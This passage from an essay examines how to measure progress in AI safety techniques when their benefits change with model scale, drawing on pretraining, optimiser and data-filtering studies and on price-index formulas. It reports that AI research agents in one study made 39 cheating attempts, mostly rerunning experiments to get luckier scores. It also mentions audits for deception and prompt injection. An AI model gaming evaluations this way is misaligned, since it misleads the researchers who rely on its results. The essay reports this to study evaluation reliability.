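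The fitted curves cross near 10^13 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute), but the fits use data only from 10^16 FLOPs upwards, where the Transformer was already ahead. Gundlach and colleagues therefore measured a gain that grows with scale, but only extrapolated the reversal at tiny scales.

Most other innovations they tested were close to scale-neutral. To check this, they built a "Retro" Transformer without four later refinements, including better ways to represent word order and to keep signals in the network at a stable size. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. This difference would still nearly double the refinements' gain between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs, but that is small compared with the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

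A second large change concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues made an influential recommendation that favoured bigger models. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan and colleagues studied, and Chinchilla's advantage grows at larger scales. The advantage never reverses, because the analysis assumes that the Chinchilla recommendation is optimal.

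Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The total gain over LSTMs was a factor of about 3,360. Moving to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and rebalancing model size and training text a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. At 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain could be as little as 20. This difference matters because Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 without distinguishing between scales.

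The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs used on the order of 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 figures extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the loss measured at 10^16 FLOPs, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes make up the larger part of the total across that range. Better tuning could also improve the LSTM, since little has been published on how to scale one.

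The results also don't explain why large gains tend to occur at large scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found such methods because they were scaling up compute, and that people limited to small training runs might develop methods that suit small runs. If so, safety research may be biased towards techniques that suit small models, because researchers do much of their trial and error on them. Researchers who select techniques this way favour a low failure rate at small scale, which can come from a low constant and reveals little about the exponent. They would have rejected the new technique in the worked example. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility for capabilities, where an algorithm could hurt small models and help large ones. The bias in safety research is an inference that no study has tested.

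### Baselines, and gains that don't multiply

When a technique's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline technique. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The models all use the same algorithm, but each uses more compute than the one before. Their compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network every time.

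In the worked example, if the old technique's budget grows fourfold each year, the new technique's gain, C^0.5/32, doubles each year, even though nobody has invented anything. The gain rises because the new technique, which already exists, becomes more valuable as models grow. Someone who already uses it gains nothing over their current method.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding of zero growth against ordinary Transformers depends on their assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's essay on their work, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two studies in which that gain increases with compute, to sevenfold at 10^22 FLOPs in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOPs in the other. If the gain does increase, growth against ordinary Transformers would be above zero, but it would still differ from growth against LSTMs, so the choice of baseline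 would still matter.

Gains can also fail to multiply when researchers combine improvements. Gundlach and colleagues measured several innovations one at a time. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the higher loss threshold, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four refinements removed from the Retro Transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because reading the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 5.9 and 2.7 respectively, but these are also below the predictions.

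One explanation is that the parts of a system work best together. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Safety techniques, which these experiments didn't include, could fall short for a simpler reason: they may stop the same failures. Suppose that refusal training and a filter on incoming requests each halve the failure rate alone. Together they leave a quarter of the failures only if each stops half of what the other misses. If both stop the same half, adding the second technique doesn't reduce failures any further. Multiplying the separately measured gains of a year's new techniques could therefore overstate the year's progress, even at a single scale.

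### Optimisers, and trends that come from tuning

A gain can appear to change with scale just because researchers tuned one technique better than another. The clearest evidence concerns optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser, and Muon is a prominent newer alternative.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. An optimiser's speed-up is the amount of training text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the optimiser needs to reach the same loss. Earlier papers had reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2, often against a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely used recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speed-up fell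 from 1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to the losses of AdamW and Muon. The curves predict that Muon would be slightly behind at 7 billion parameters, reversing the ranking. But the predicted gap is only about 0.002, and the typical errors of the two fits are 0.003 and 0.005, so the fits are too imprecise to show which optimiser would win. DeepSeek-V4, which *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes as a frontier-scale model, uses Muon. That makes a large disadvantage at scale less likely, although a developer's choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

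Later work suggests that the shrinking gain came partly from tuning. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used similar model designs but followed a rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) for each model size. The speed-up from Muon and two related optimisers then stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the speed-up soon disappeared as the models grew.

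In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) likewise associate the shrinking gains with the usual constant weight decay. When they replaced it with a method that holds the size of the parameters and their updates fixed, Muon was 20 to 30% faster than versions with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

Poor tuning of the baseline can also hide a growing gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a version of Muon with a different weight decay schedule. On very small models, almost all of this version's advantage disappeared once ordinary Muon was well tuned. As models grew, the part of the advantage due to tuning shrank, while the small real part increased. This trend is tentative because it rests on three model sizes, two of them with a single seed per setting.

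Compute-equivalent gains are especially sensitive to such errors because the exponents are small, so a small mistake in tuning can look like a large gain or loss. Qiu and colleagues note that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. In the worked example, halving the old technique's failure rate takes a 1,024-fold increase in compute.

The same problem could affect safety comparisons. Settings that suit a technique on a small model may suit it badly on a larger one, while the technique it is compared with may be less sensitive to its settings. Giving both techniques the same settings doesn't solve this, because even similar optimisers can need very different settings, as Wen, Hall and colleagues found. Shared settings might also have favoured different algorithms at different sizes in Li's study of post-training algorithms, where the ranking on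 school mathematics almost completely reversed. To show that two safety techniques have different exponents, researchers would need to tune both at every size, or choose settings using a rule known to work as models grow.

Which technique looks better can also depend on whether training is measured in steps, time or compute. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of training steps. But each of Muon's steps took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate levels of loss in less time. Similarly, Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute.

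### Measured crossings

Some rankings have reversed within the range tested. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten model designs and found that the best one could change with scale. According to a later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), the ordinary Transformer scales best overall, though other designs may do better at particular sizes. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), optimisers that use only the direction of each adjustment could beat their rivals when each step used a large batch of text, but lost this advantage on larger models.

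Data filtering offers a clearer case. Developers usually train on only a small part of the text they collect from the web, selecting it for quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the text when it ran out. As compute increased, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. Models with at least 330 million parameters performed better with it than with any of the five filtered versions, if they were trained for long enough.

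Low-quality text seems to confuse small models, while large ones can learn something useful from it. Filtering therefore helps when compute is scarce but wastes information when text is scarce. For a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the unfiltered text could beat using one standard filter from about 10^30 FLOPs, far beyond current training runs.

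The best strength of a filter can also change gradually. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates that the best share of text to keep grows with compute C, as C^0.14 for one collection and C^0.25 for another. In the first collection, the best share moved from the top 3% of documents towards the top 10% as compute increased. Any two fixed filters would then swap rank at some level of compute, but a developer who adjusted the filter would see no abrupt change. Safety techniques with an adjustable strength might behave the same way.

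The third case is particularly relevant to safety because it concerns what happens after further training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower task) and measured how well the models learned the task and how much they forgot. The study included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

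Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning it was better only for models pretrained on relatively little text. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook it at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. At 100 tokens per parameter, then, Muon is better at 30 million parameters and AdamW is better at 600 million. The crossing point depends on both model size and the amount of text, so plotting results against a single measure of scale can hide part of the explanation. Because safety training often comes after pretraining, a choice that looks better at every size before safety training could still be worse after it.

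### When the multiplier has no value

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, one finds the amount of compute at which the old technique matches the new one. This is easy with pretraining loss, which falls steadily as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the gain can be undefined if a method stops improving, since no amount of compute would reach the required result.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, calculated such a multiplier for a safety technique. They removed medical text from the pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, filtering individual tokens was equivalent to dividing compute by more than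 7,000, and filtering whole documents by about 30. Both effects grew with scale, which is the opposite of Mohri and colleagues' trend because the aim here is to prevent learning instead of improving it.

The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it appears to depend on extending the unfiltered models' curve below the smallest model. The models in the study cover a factor of only roughly 900 in compute, if training text grew in proportion to model size. The method also works only for loss. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance, and smaller unfiltered models were too weak to give a useful signal. Many amounts of compute would match a score at chance, so exam scores can't provide a multiplier.

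Failure rates pose a harder problem because they can rise with scale. In Kumar and colleagues' study, standard DPO's rate of harmful responses rose with model size, while the staged version's stayed low. If that trend continued, a larger model with standard training would be even further behind, so the staged version's 29-point lead at 8 billion parameters would have no equivalent in extra compute.

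If the old technique's failure rate falls and then rises with scale, a new technique can even have two different gains. Suppose the old technique has a failure rate of 20% at 100 units of compute, 10% at 10,000 and 20% again at 1,000,000, changing by 5 points with each tenfold increase. A new technique has a failure rate of 15% at 10,000 units. The old one reaches 15% at both 1,000 and 100,000 units, so the new technique's gain is either 0.1 or 10. Yet at 10,000 units the new technique is worse, with 15% against 10%. If its failure rate were 5% instead, it would be better, but its gain would be undefined because the old technique never reaches 5%.

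Even a well-defined multiplier can be a poor guide for safety. The old-technique model that matches the new one may have been trained with 31 times the compute, so it would probably be more capable and could do more harm when it fails. A developer usually wants to know which technique leaves fewer failures on the model it plans to release. It can find out by comparing the two techniques' failure rates on that model, whether failures rise or fall with scale.

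## Predicting frontier results from small runs

Few researchers have access to the models that developers plan to release, and those who do can't afford to try every candidate on them. Most claims about large models therefore begin as results on small ones. Getting from one to the other takes five steps:

1. choose a ladder of model sizes, up to the largest the budget allows;
2. tune each technique at each size;
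3. predict the result at the target size, either by assuming that the ranking will hold or by extending a curve for each technique;
4. estimate how wrong the prediction could be;
5. test the leading candidates at the target size.

Most of the evidence on how well these steps work comes from pretraining, where researchers use small models to choose training data and settings. Two 2026 studies of safety techniques also tried to apply results from small models to larger ones.

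### The bottom of the ladder

A ladder needs enough model sizes to show a trend and at least one more to test it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 to 134 million, and reserved models of 268 million for the final test. A safety study with only two or three sizes needs all of them to fit the trend, so it has none left for testing.

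The smallest models take little compute to train, but they may lack the ability that a test is meant to measure. If a model can't write working code, it scores close to zero however it was trained, so the scores can't be used to compare training methods. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with safety tests. They excluded any test on which the untreated model scored below 5%, because a score that low might reflect a missing ability instead of misbehaviour.

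Small runs sometimes predict larger ones better when they are scored with a finer measure than accuracy. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well small models predict which pretraining data will be best for a larger one. On two coding tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for this, but the probability they assigned to the correct answer predicted the better dataset in about 80% of comparisons. Using probability instead of accuracy didn't help on two mathematics tests. A safety test might record the probability of a harmful answer even when the model refused, but *DataDecide* includes no safety tests.

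Some techniques also need abilities that small models lack. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. A researcher who starts with the smallest models could discard such ideas before trying them on models large enough for them to work.

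### Tuning every candidate at every size

Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings and measured the share whose loss was within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. This share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of finding at least one this good at the smaller size, and 73% at the larger. If two techniques are equally hard to tune and each gets four tries, both will be well tuned in 8% of comparisons at the smaller size and 54% at the larger.

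This sensitivity can hide a trend. With 4 settings per model size, the losses followed no visible curve. With 16 they were still too noisy to fit, and with 64 a curve appeared but predicted larger models poorly. The prediction was accurate only with 256 settings per size. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered much less. Lourie and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to poor tuning, whereas some researchers had concluded that small models are unreliable guides to larger ones. A thorough search is practical for the smallest models, which train in under an hour on one chip.

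Each candidate also needs its own settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did better at another ordinary rate that was slightly higher.

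A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. When a model takes one training step with learning rate η, its loss on separate validation data changes by about

−ηA + (η²/2)B

A measures how well the training data push the model towards lower validation loss, and B measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along the way. As an invented example, suppose one dataset has A = 2 and B = 2 and another has A = 3 and B = 6. The second dataset lowers the loss more when η is below 0.5, and the first lowers it more when η is above 0.5.

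Shared settings can therefore create a false reversal between model sizes, even if the same candidate would win at both with proper tuning.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the η² term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, comparing the rankings from small models with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The Spearman rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model at rates below 0.0001. If scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that about 78% and 88% of pairs are in the right order.

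A tiny learning rate may not suit safety training because it changes the model very little, and some safety techniques may show their benefits or side effects only after changing it substantially. Tuning each technique separately avoids that problem but takes more compute.

### How often the small-scale winner wins

*DataDecide* provides the best estimate of how often a ranking carries over. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better on small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs predicted correctly is the decision accuracy. It is closely related to Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement between rankings used earlier for mathematics scores:

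decision accuracy = (1 + τ)/2

The ranking at 150 million parameters had a decision accuracy of about 80%, or a τ of 0.6. In Li's study of post-training algorithms, the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters correctly predicted only one pair in ten at 7 billion under strict marking.

A decision accuracy of 80% means that about 60 of the 300 pairs were put in the wrong order, even though the larger models used only about 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones. Some of these errors matter little because the two datasets were nearly equal. For some datasets, accuracy at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 points. But the 80% also includes easy pairs, in which one dataset was much worse. A measure of progress usually compares the best techniques from two different years, which are likely to be closer together, so decision accuracy would probably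 be lower.

Predictability varied greatly between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which dataset was better with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than chance until they used partly trained models of the target size. Decision accuracy on one safety test may therefore be a poor predictor of decision accuracy on another.

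Wang and colleagues criticise *DataDecide* for using the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. The larger models weren't tuned separately for each dataset either, so the 80% is the accuracy of predicting results at those settings, and a different dataset might have won after tuning.

### Extending a curve

Curves fitted to small runs can in principle predict that a ranking will reverse at larger scale, whereas carrying over the small-run ranking assumes that it won't. Yet none of the eight curve-fitting methods in *DataDecide* gave better decisions for the same compute than a ranking at a single size. The fitted trends often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it difficult to distinguish true crossings from noise.

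Small errors in a fitted curve grow as it is extrapolated. If a failure rate falls as a power of compute and the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.05, the prediction is off by 12% after a tenfold increase in compute and by 41% after a thousandfold one. Even with well-tuned models, Lourie, Cho and colleagues advise against relying on exact extrapolated losses. They suggest using small runs to learn how a design behaves with scale, for instance whether its advantage grows.

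Test scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, or were too noisy to show a trend. The same task could also show different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different question format and model design.

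Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two datasets by plotting their scores on a question-answering test against their loss. Which dataset looked better depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or on computer code.

Failure rates are test scores too, and in the safety studies described earlier they sometimes rose with model size and sometimes fell. A smooth curve fitted to the failure rates of three models is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate of a model a hundred times larger.

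### Keeping a shortlist

More precise tests on small models don't remove the risk of a reversal. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, show why with a simple identity, given here for failure rates instead of loss. Suppose that technique B beats technique A by m points on small models. Let δ be the change in a technique's failure rate between the small and the large model. Then

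A's lead on the large model = δ(B) − δ(A) − m

In the running example, the new technique's failure rate is 5% on small models and 25% on frontier models, while the old technique's is 20% on both. The new technique therefore leads by 15 points on small models but trails by 5 points on frontier models. A million test cases on small models would measure the 15-point lead almost exactly but give no information about the 20-point rise in the new technique's failure rate.

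Wang and Kanamori observed such reversals when they varied how many times they repeated a scarce collection of text during pretraining. On mathematical text, 16 repetitions gave a lower loss than 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 did better at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons between training runs, with half as much training. A formula fitted to the smallest models wrongly predicted that 4 repetitions would be best at that size.

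A shortlist worked better than a single prediction. Wang and Kanamori measured how far each number of repetitions fell short of the best one at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters. For each number, they fitted a line to the shortfall against the logarithm of model size and extended it to the target size. They then kept the three numbers with the smallest predicted shortfall. The shortlists for collections of medical and legal text both contained the best of the seven options at 520 million parameters. Keeping the three best options at 80 million parameters, without extrapolating, gave worse results on both collections. The small runs and the three large ones together would use about 66% less compute than running all seven options at the large size.

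Researchers could apply the same rule to safety techniques tested at three model sizes, since each option has its own line. No one has shown that the rule would work for safety techniques, and the step from 80 to 520 million parameters is only a factor of 6.5. Still, making a shortlist that includes the best technique is easier than identifying the best technique itself.

The most useful measure of error here is regret, the loss from using the chosen technique instead of the best one. In the running example, someone who picks the new technique for a frontier model has a regret of 5 points. A shortlist with both techniques has no regret if someone tests both at frontier scale. Li also recommends testing at the scale of intended use.

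### Why the best of 150 scores is too good

Chen and colleagues chose the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each failure. Choosing this way makes the winner look better than it is, and the bias can be large enough to create a false reversal.

Suppose that 150 techniques all have a true failure rate of 20%, and that researchers test each on 200 separate questions. The standard error of each measured rate is about 2.8 percentage points. The lowest of 150 such results is, on average, about 2.65 standard errors below the true rate, so the "best" technique appears to have a failure rate of about 13% even though it is no better than the others.

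In practice, the techniques' true failure rates also vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2.8 points around the same average of 20%. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the lowest is about 9%. Half of that technique's apparent advantage over the average is luck, so its true rate is about 15%.

We can compare this winner with last year's technique, which has a true failure rate of 12%, measured accurately. We assume that neither technique's true rate changes with model size.

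| | Small models, as measured | Small models, true rate | Frontier models, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's technique | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Winner of this year's search | 9% | 15% | 15% |

Last year's technique was better at both scales, even though the ranking appears to reverse between small and frontier models. The bias is smaller if every technique is tested on the same questions, as in Chen and colleagues' study. Some of the luck is then shared, although differences between training runs remain.

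Automated researchers can make the bias worse. Chen and colleagues found 39 attempts at cheating, 26 of which were reruns in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study, an agent tried many seeds, chose the best resulting model, and used it to train the next generation.

The remedy is to retest the winner on new questions and with new training runs before moving to a larger model. Chen and colleagues did part of this with Petri, an automated auditor whose scores they had not used to choose the methods. Petri holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and scores the model's behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the model scored 7.5 untreated, 5.4 with a mid-ranked method and 5.7 with the winner. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and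 2.1, in the same order.

Most of the gain over no treatment therefore appeared in the new test, but the winner's lead over an average method nearly or entirely disappeared. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The original ranking may have reflected luck, or the audit may measure somewhat different behaviour from the original tests. The model was the same size throughout, so a method can lose its lead even when scale doesn't change.

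### Two attempts to move up in scale

In a study published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training, the teacher-and-student problem that Burns and colleagues studied. The score was again the performance gap recovered. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

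The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another of their leading methods recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, so a method could fail on a new task even when the models stayed the same.

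The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, calls this idea the agents' most effective method. But the full report calls it one of the top ideas and gives it a score of 0.78 on the small models, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested on Sonnet 4.

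The method was meant to find and correct doubtful labels by comparing the teacher's labels with the untrained student's own preferences. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, by forcing a one-word choice between two answers. The dataset had also changed, so model size may not have been the cause. The trial also doesn't show that the ranking of methods reversed, because the report gives no Sonnet 4 results for the human-tuned methods, which might also have gained nothing.

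Chen and colleagues' study followed in August and had more success. Their methods still produced gains on larger models, on tests that the agents had not seen during the search. But these were gains over no treatment, and the study tried only one method per failure on the larger model, so it could not check whether the methods ranked the same way at both sizes. A lower-ranked method might have done better on the larger model.

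In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only design training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. According to Anthropic, this solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably slightly too high because it is the best of many attempts on the audit that guided the search.

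The search behind that result took place on the large model from the start, so the result isn't evidence that small-model findings carry over to production models. It does show that a developer can post-train a production-grade model dozens of times, which makes it realistic for a company with access to test a shortlist of three or four techniques at that scale.

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches directly on larger models, scoring 340 attempts on one with 32 billion parameters and 227 on one with 72 billion. Running the small-model winners and their closest rivals on these models would have tested whether the ranking held at the larger sizes.

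### The dispute over access to frontier models

People have long disagreed about whether safety research needs frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic said that the need to do safety research on frontier systems was a major reason for its existence. Supporters argue that some dangers, such as deception, may appear only in highly capable models, and that some safety techniques may work only on them. Critics reply that researchers can do much of the important work with theory or smaller models. Some see the argument as an excuse to build more capable, and therefore more dangerous, systems.

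To compare these positions with published research, a 2026 study used a language model to classify 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their main results depended on advanced models. For 44 of them, there was too little evidence to classify. Of the other 477, 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model, 157 (32.9%) benefited from stronger models but didn't need them, and 307 (64.4%) established their results with weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model.

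These figures weaken the claim that safety research generally requires frontier models. However, a human who checked ten of the classifications agreed with the language model on only five. All five disagreements were by one step on a four-step scale, and none involved the frontier-dependent category. The count also omits unpublished work inside AI companies, which may depend on frontier models the most.

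Even a perfect count would not show whether techniques that win on small models also win on frontier models, because it classifies a contribution by the kind of model needed to establish its main result. In the running example, a paper introducing the new technique could correctly report that failures on small models fell from 20% to 5%. The count would classify the paper as not needing a frontier model, even though the technique is worse than its predecessor at frontier scale.

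Small models may therefore be enough to invent useful techniques, as critics of Anthropic's position argue, but measuring progress at frontier scale still requires testing on frontier models. If those tests only have to compare a few finalists, outside researchers could do most of the work on small models and would need access to frontier models only at the end. They would need access earlier for techniques that work only on large models, because a shortlist based on small runs would leave those out.

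## Weighting the scales: fixed and changing baskets

Even if researchers tested every technique at every scale, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each scale before they could calculate a single figure for a year's progress. Price statisticians have spent two centuries deciding how to weight items such as bread, rent and bus fares. Their formulas also work for failure rates, although some of the reasoning behind them does not apply.

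### Pricing a basket of goods

A price index summarises how prices changed between two dates. *At What Price?* (2002), the National Research Council's review of the American consumer price index, explains that because prices rise by different amounts, an index has to give more weight to the goods on which people spend more.

The simplest method is to choose a list of goods, with an amount of each, and compare what this basket costs at the two dates. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, trace the idea to the Massachusetts legislature, which used a basket to adjust soldiers' pay during the American Revolution. Joseph Lowe set out the method in detail in 1823. If p0 and p1 are the prices of a good at the two dates, and q is the amount of it in the basket, then

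Lowe index = Σ(p1 × q) / Σ(p0 × q)

where Σ means adding up over all the goods.

The result depends on whose purchases fill the basket. In 1871 Laspeyres proposed the amounts that people bought in the earlier period (q0), and in 1874 Paasche proposed those of the later period (q1):

Laspeyres index = Σ(p1 × q0) / Σ(p0 × q0)

Paasche index = Σ(p1 × q1) / Σ(p0 × q1)

Suppose the price of butter rises from 1 to 2 while margarine stays at 1, and a family switches from 8 packs of butter and 2 of margarine to 2 of butter and 8 of margarine. The cost of the old basket rises from 10 to 18, so the base-weighted (Laspeyres) index is 1.8. The cost of the new basket rises from 10 to 12, so the current-weighted (Paasche) index is 1.2. Diewert (2021), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls the two formulas equally plausible.

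Statistical offices learn prices much sooner than quantities, so they have mostly preferred older baskets. The American index for October 1999 came out the following month, but its basket came from surveys of 1993 to 1995. Canada still uses a fixed basket of Lowe's type, according to Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper*.

### Why Fisher took the geometric mean

An obvious compromise is to average the two indexes. For the family, the ordinary average is (1.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.5. Suppose prices and purchases then return to their starting point. The two indexes for the return are 1/1.2 and 1/1.8, and their average is 0.694. Multiplying the two changes gives 1.5 × 0.694 = 1.04, a rise of 4% even though every price is back where it began.

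The time reversal test rules this out by requiring the index from the second date to the first to be the reciprocal of the index from the first to the second. The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes both fail it. So many formulas failed that in 1896 the Dutch economist Pierson proposed giving up index numbers altogether.

The geometric mean passes. This is the Fisher index, which Irving Fisher championed in 1922:

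Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

No other even-handed average passes, and the proof is short. Let m(L, P) be an average that treats the Laspeyres index L and the Paasche index P alike, and that doubles when both of them double. Swapping the dates turns L into 1/P and P into 1/L. Multiplying both of these by L × P gives back P and L in their original sizes, so

m(1/P, 1/L) = m(L, P) / (L × P)

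The time reversal test requires the left-hand side to equal 1/m(L, P), so m(L, P)² = L × P and m is the geometric mean.

Diewert and Shimizu list 21 properties that a good index might have, and the Fisher index is the only formula with all of them. This argument depends on the assumption that neither date deserves priority. Diewert notes that time reversal may matter less when an index is used to compensate people for price rises, because compensation has a natural starting date.

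### Failure rates in place of prices

One can apply these formulas to safety techniques by replacing the price with the failure rate and the quantity with each scale's share of use. The basket becomes a mix of model sizes, and the overall failure rate of that mix replaces the basket's cost. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services, but it concerns what providers charge. Applying the formulas to failure rates is an extrapolation from price statistics, not an established method.

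In the running example, the old technique leaves a failure rate of 20% at both scales, while the new one leaves 5% on small models and 25% on frontier models. Suppose that small models account for 90% of use in the first year and frontier models for 10%, and that the shares change to 20% and 80% in the second year, when everyone adopts the new technique. Then

base-weighted index = (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25) / 20 = 0.35

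current-weighted index = (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25) / 20 = 1.05

Fisher index = √(0.35 × 1.05) = 0.61

Failures fell by 65%, rose by 5% or fell by 39%, depending on the formula.

The overall failure rate that people experienced rose from 20% to 21%. Price statisticians split such a change into a price part and a quantity part, whose product must equal the total change. With base weights, the new technique (the price part) multiplied the failure rate by 0.35, and the move to frontier models (the quantity part) multiplied it by 3. With current weights, the technique multiplied it by 1.05 and the move had no effect. Both accounts explain the whole change, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

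Frontier developers could also keep the old technique. The two indexes would then be 0.325 and 0.85, which correspond to falls in failures of 67.5% and 15%.

The same shift in use gives these results for the four ways in which a gain can depend on scale:

| Case | New technique, small models | New technique, frontier models | Base-weighted | Current-weighted | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
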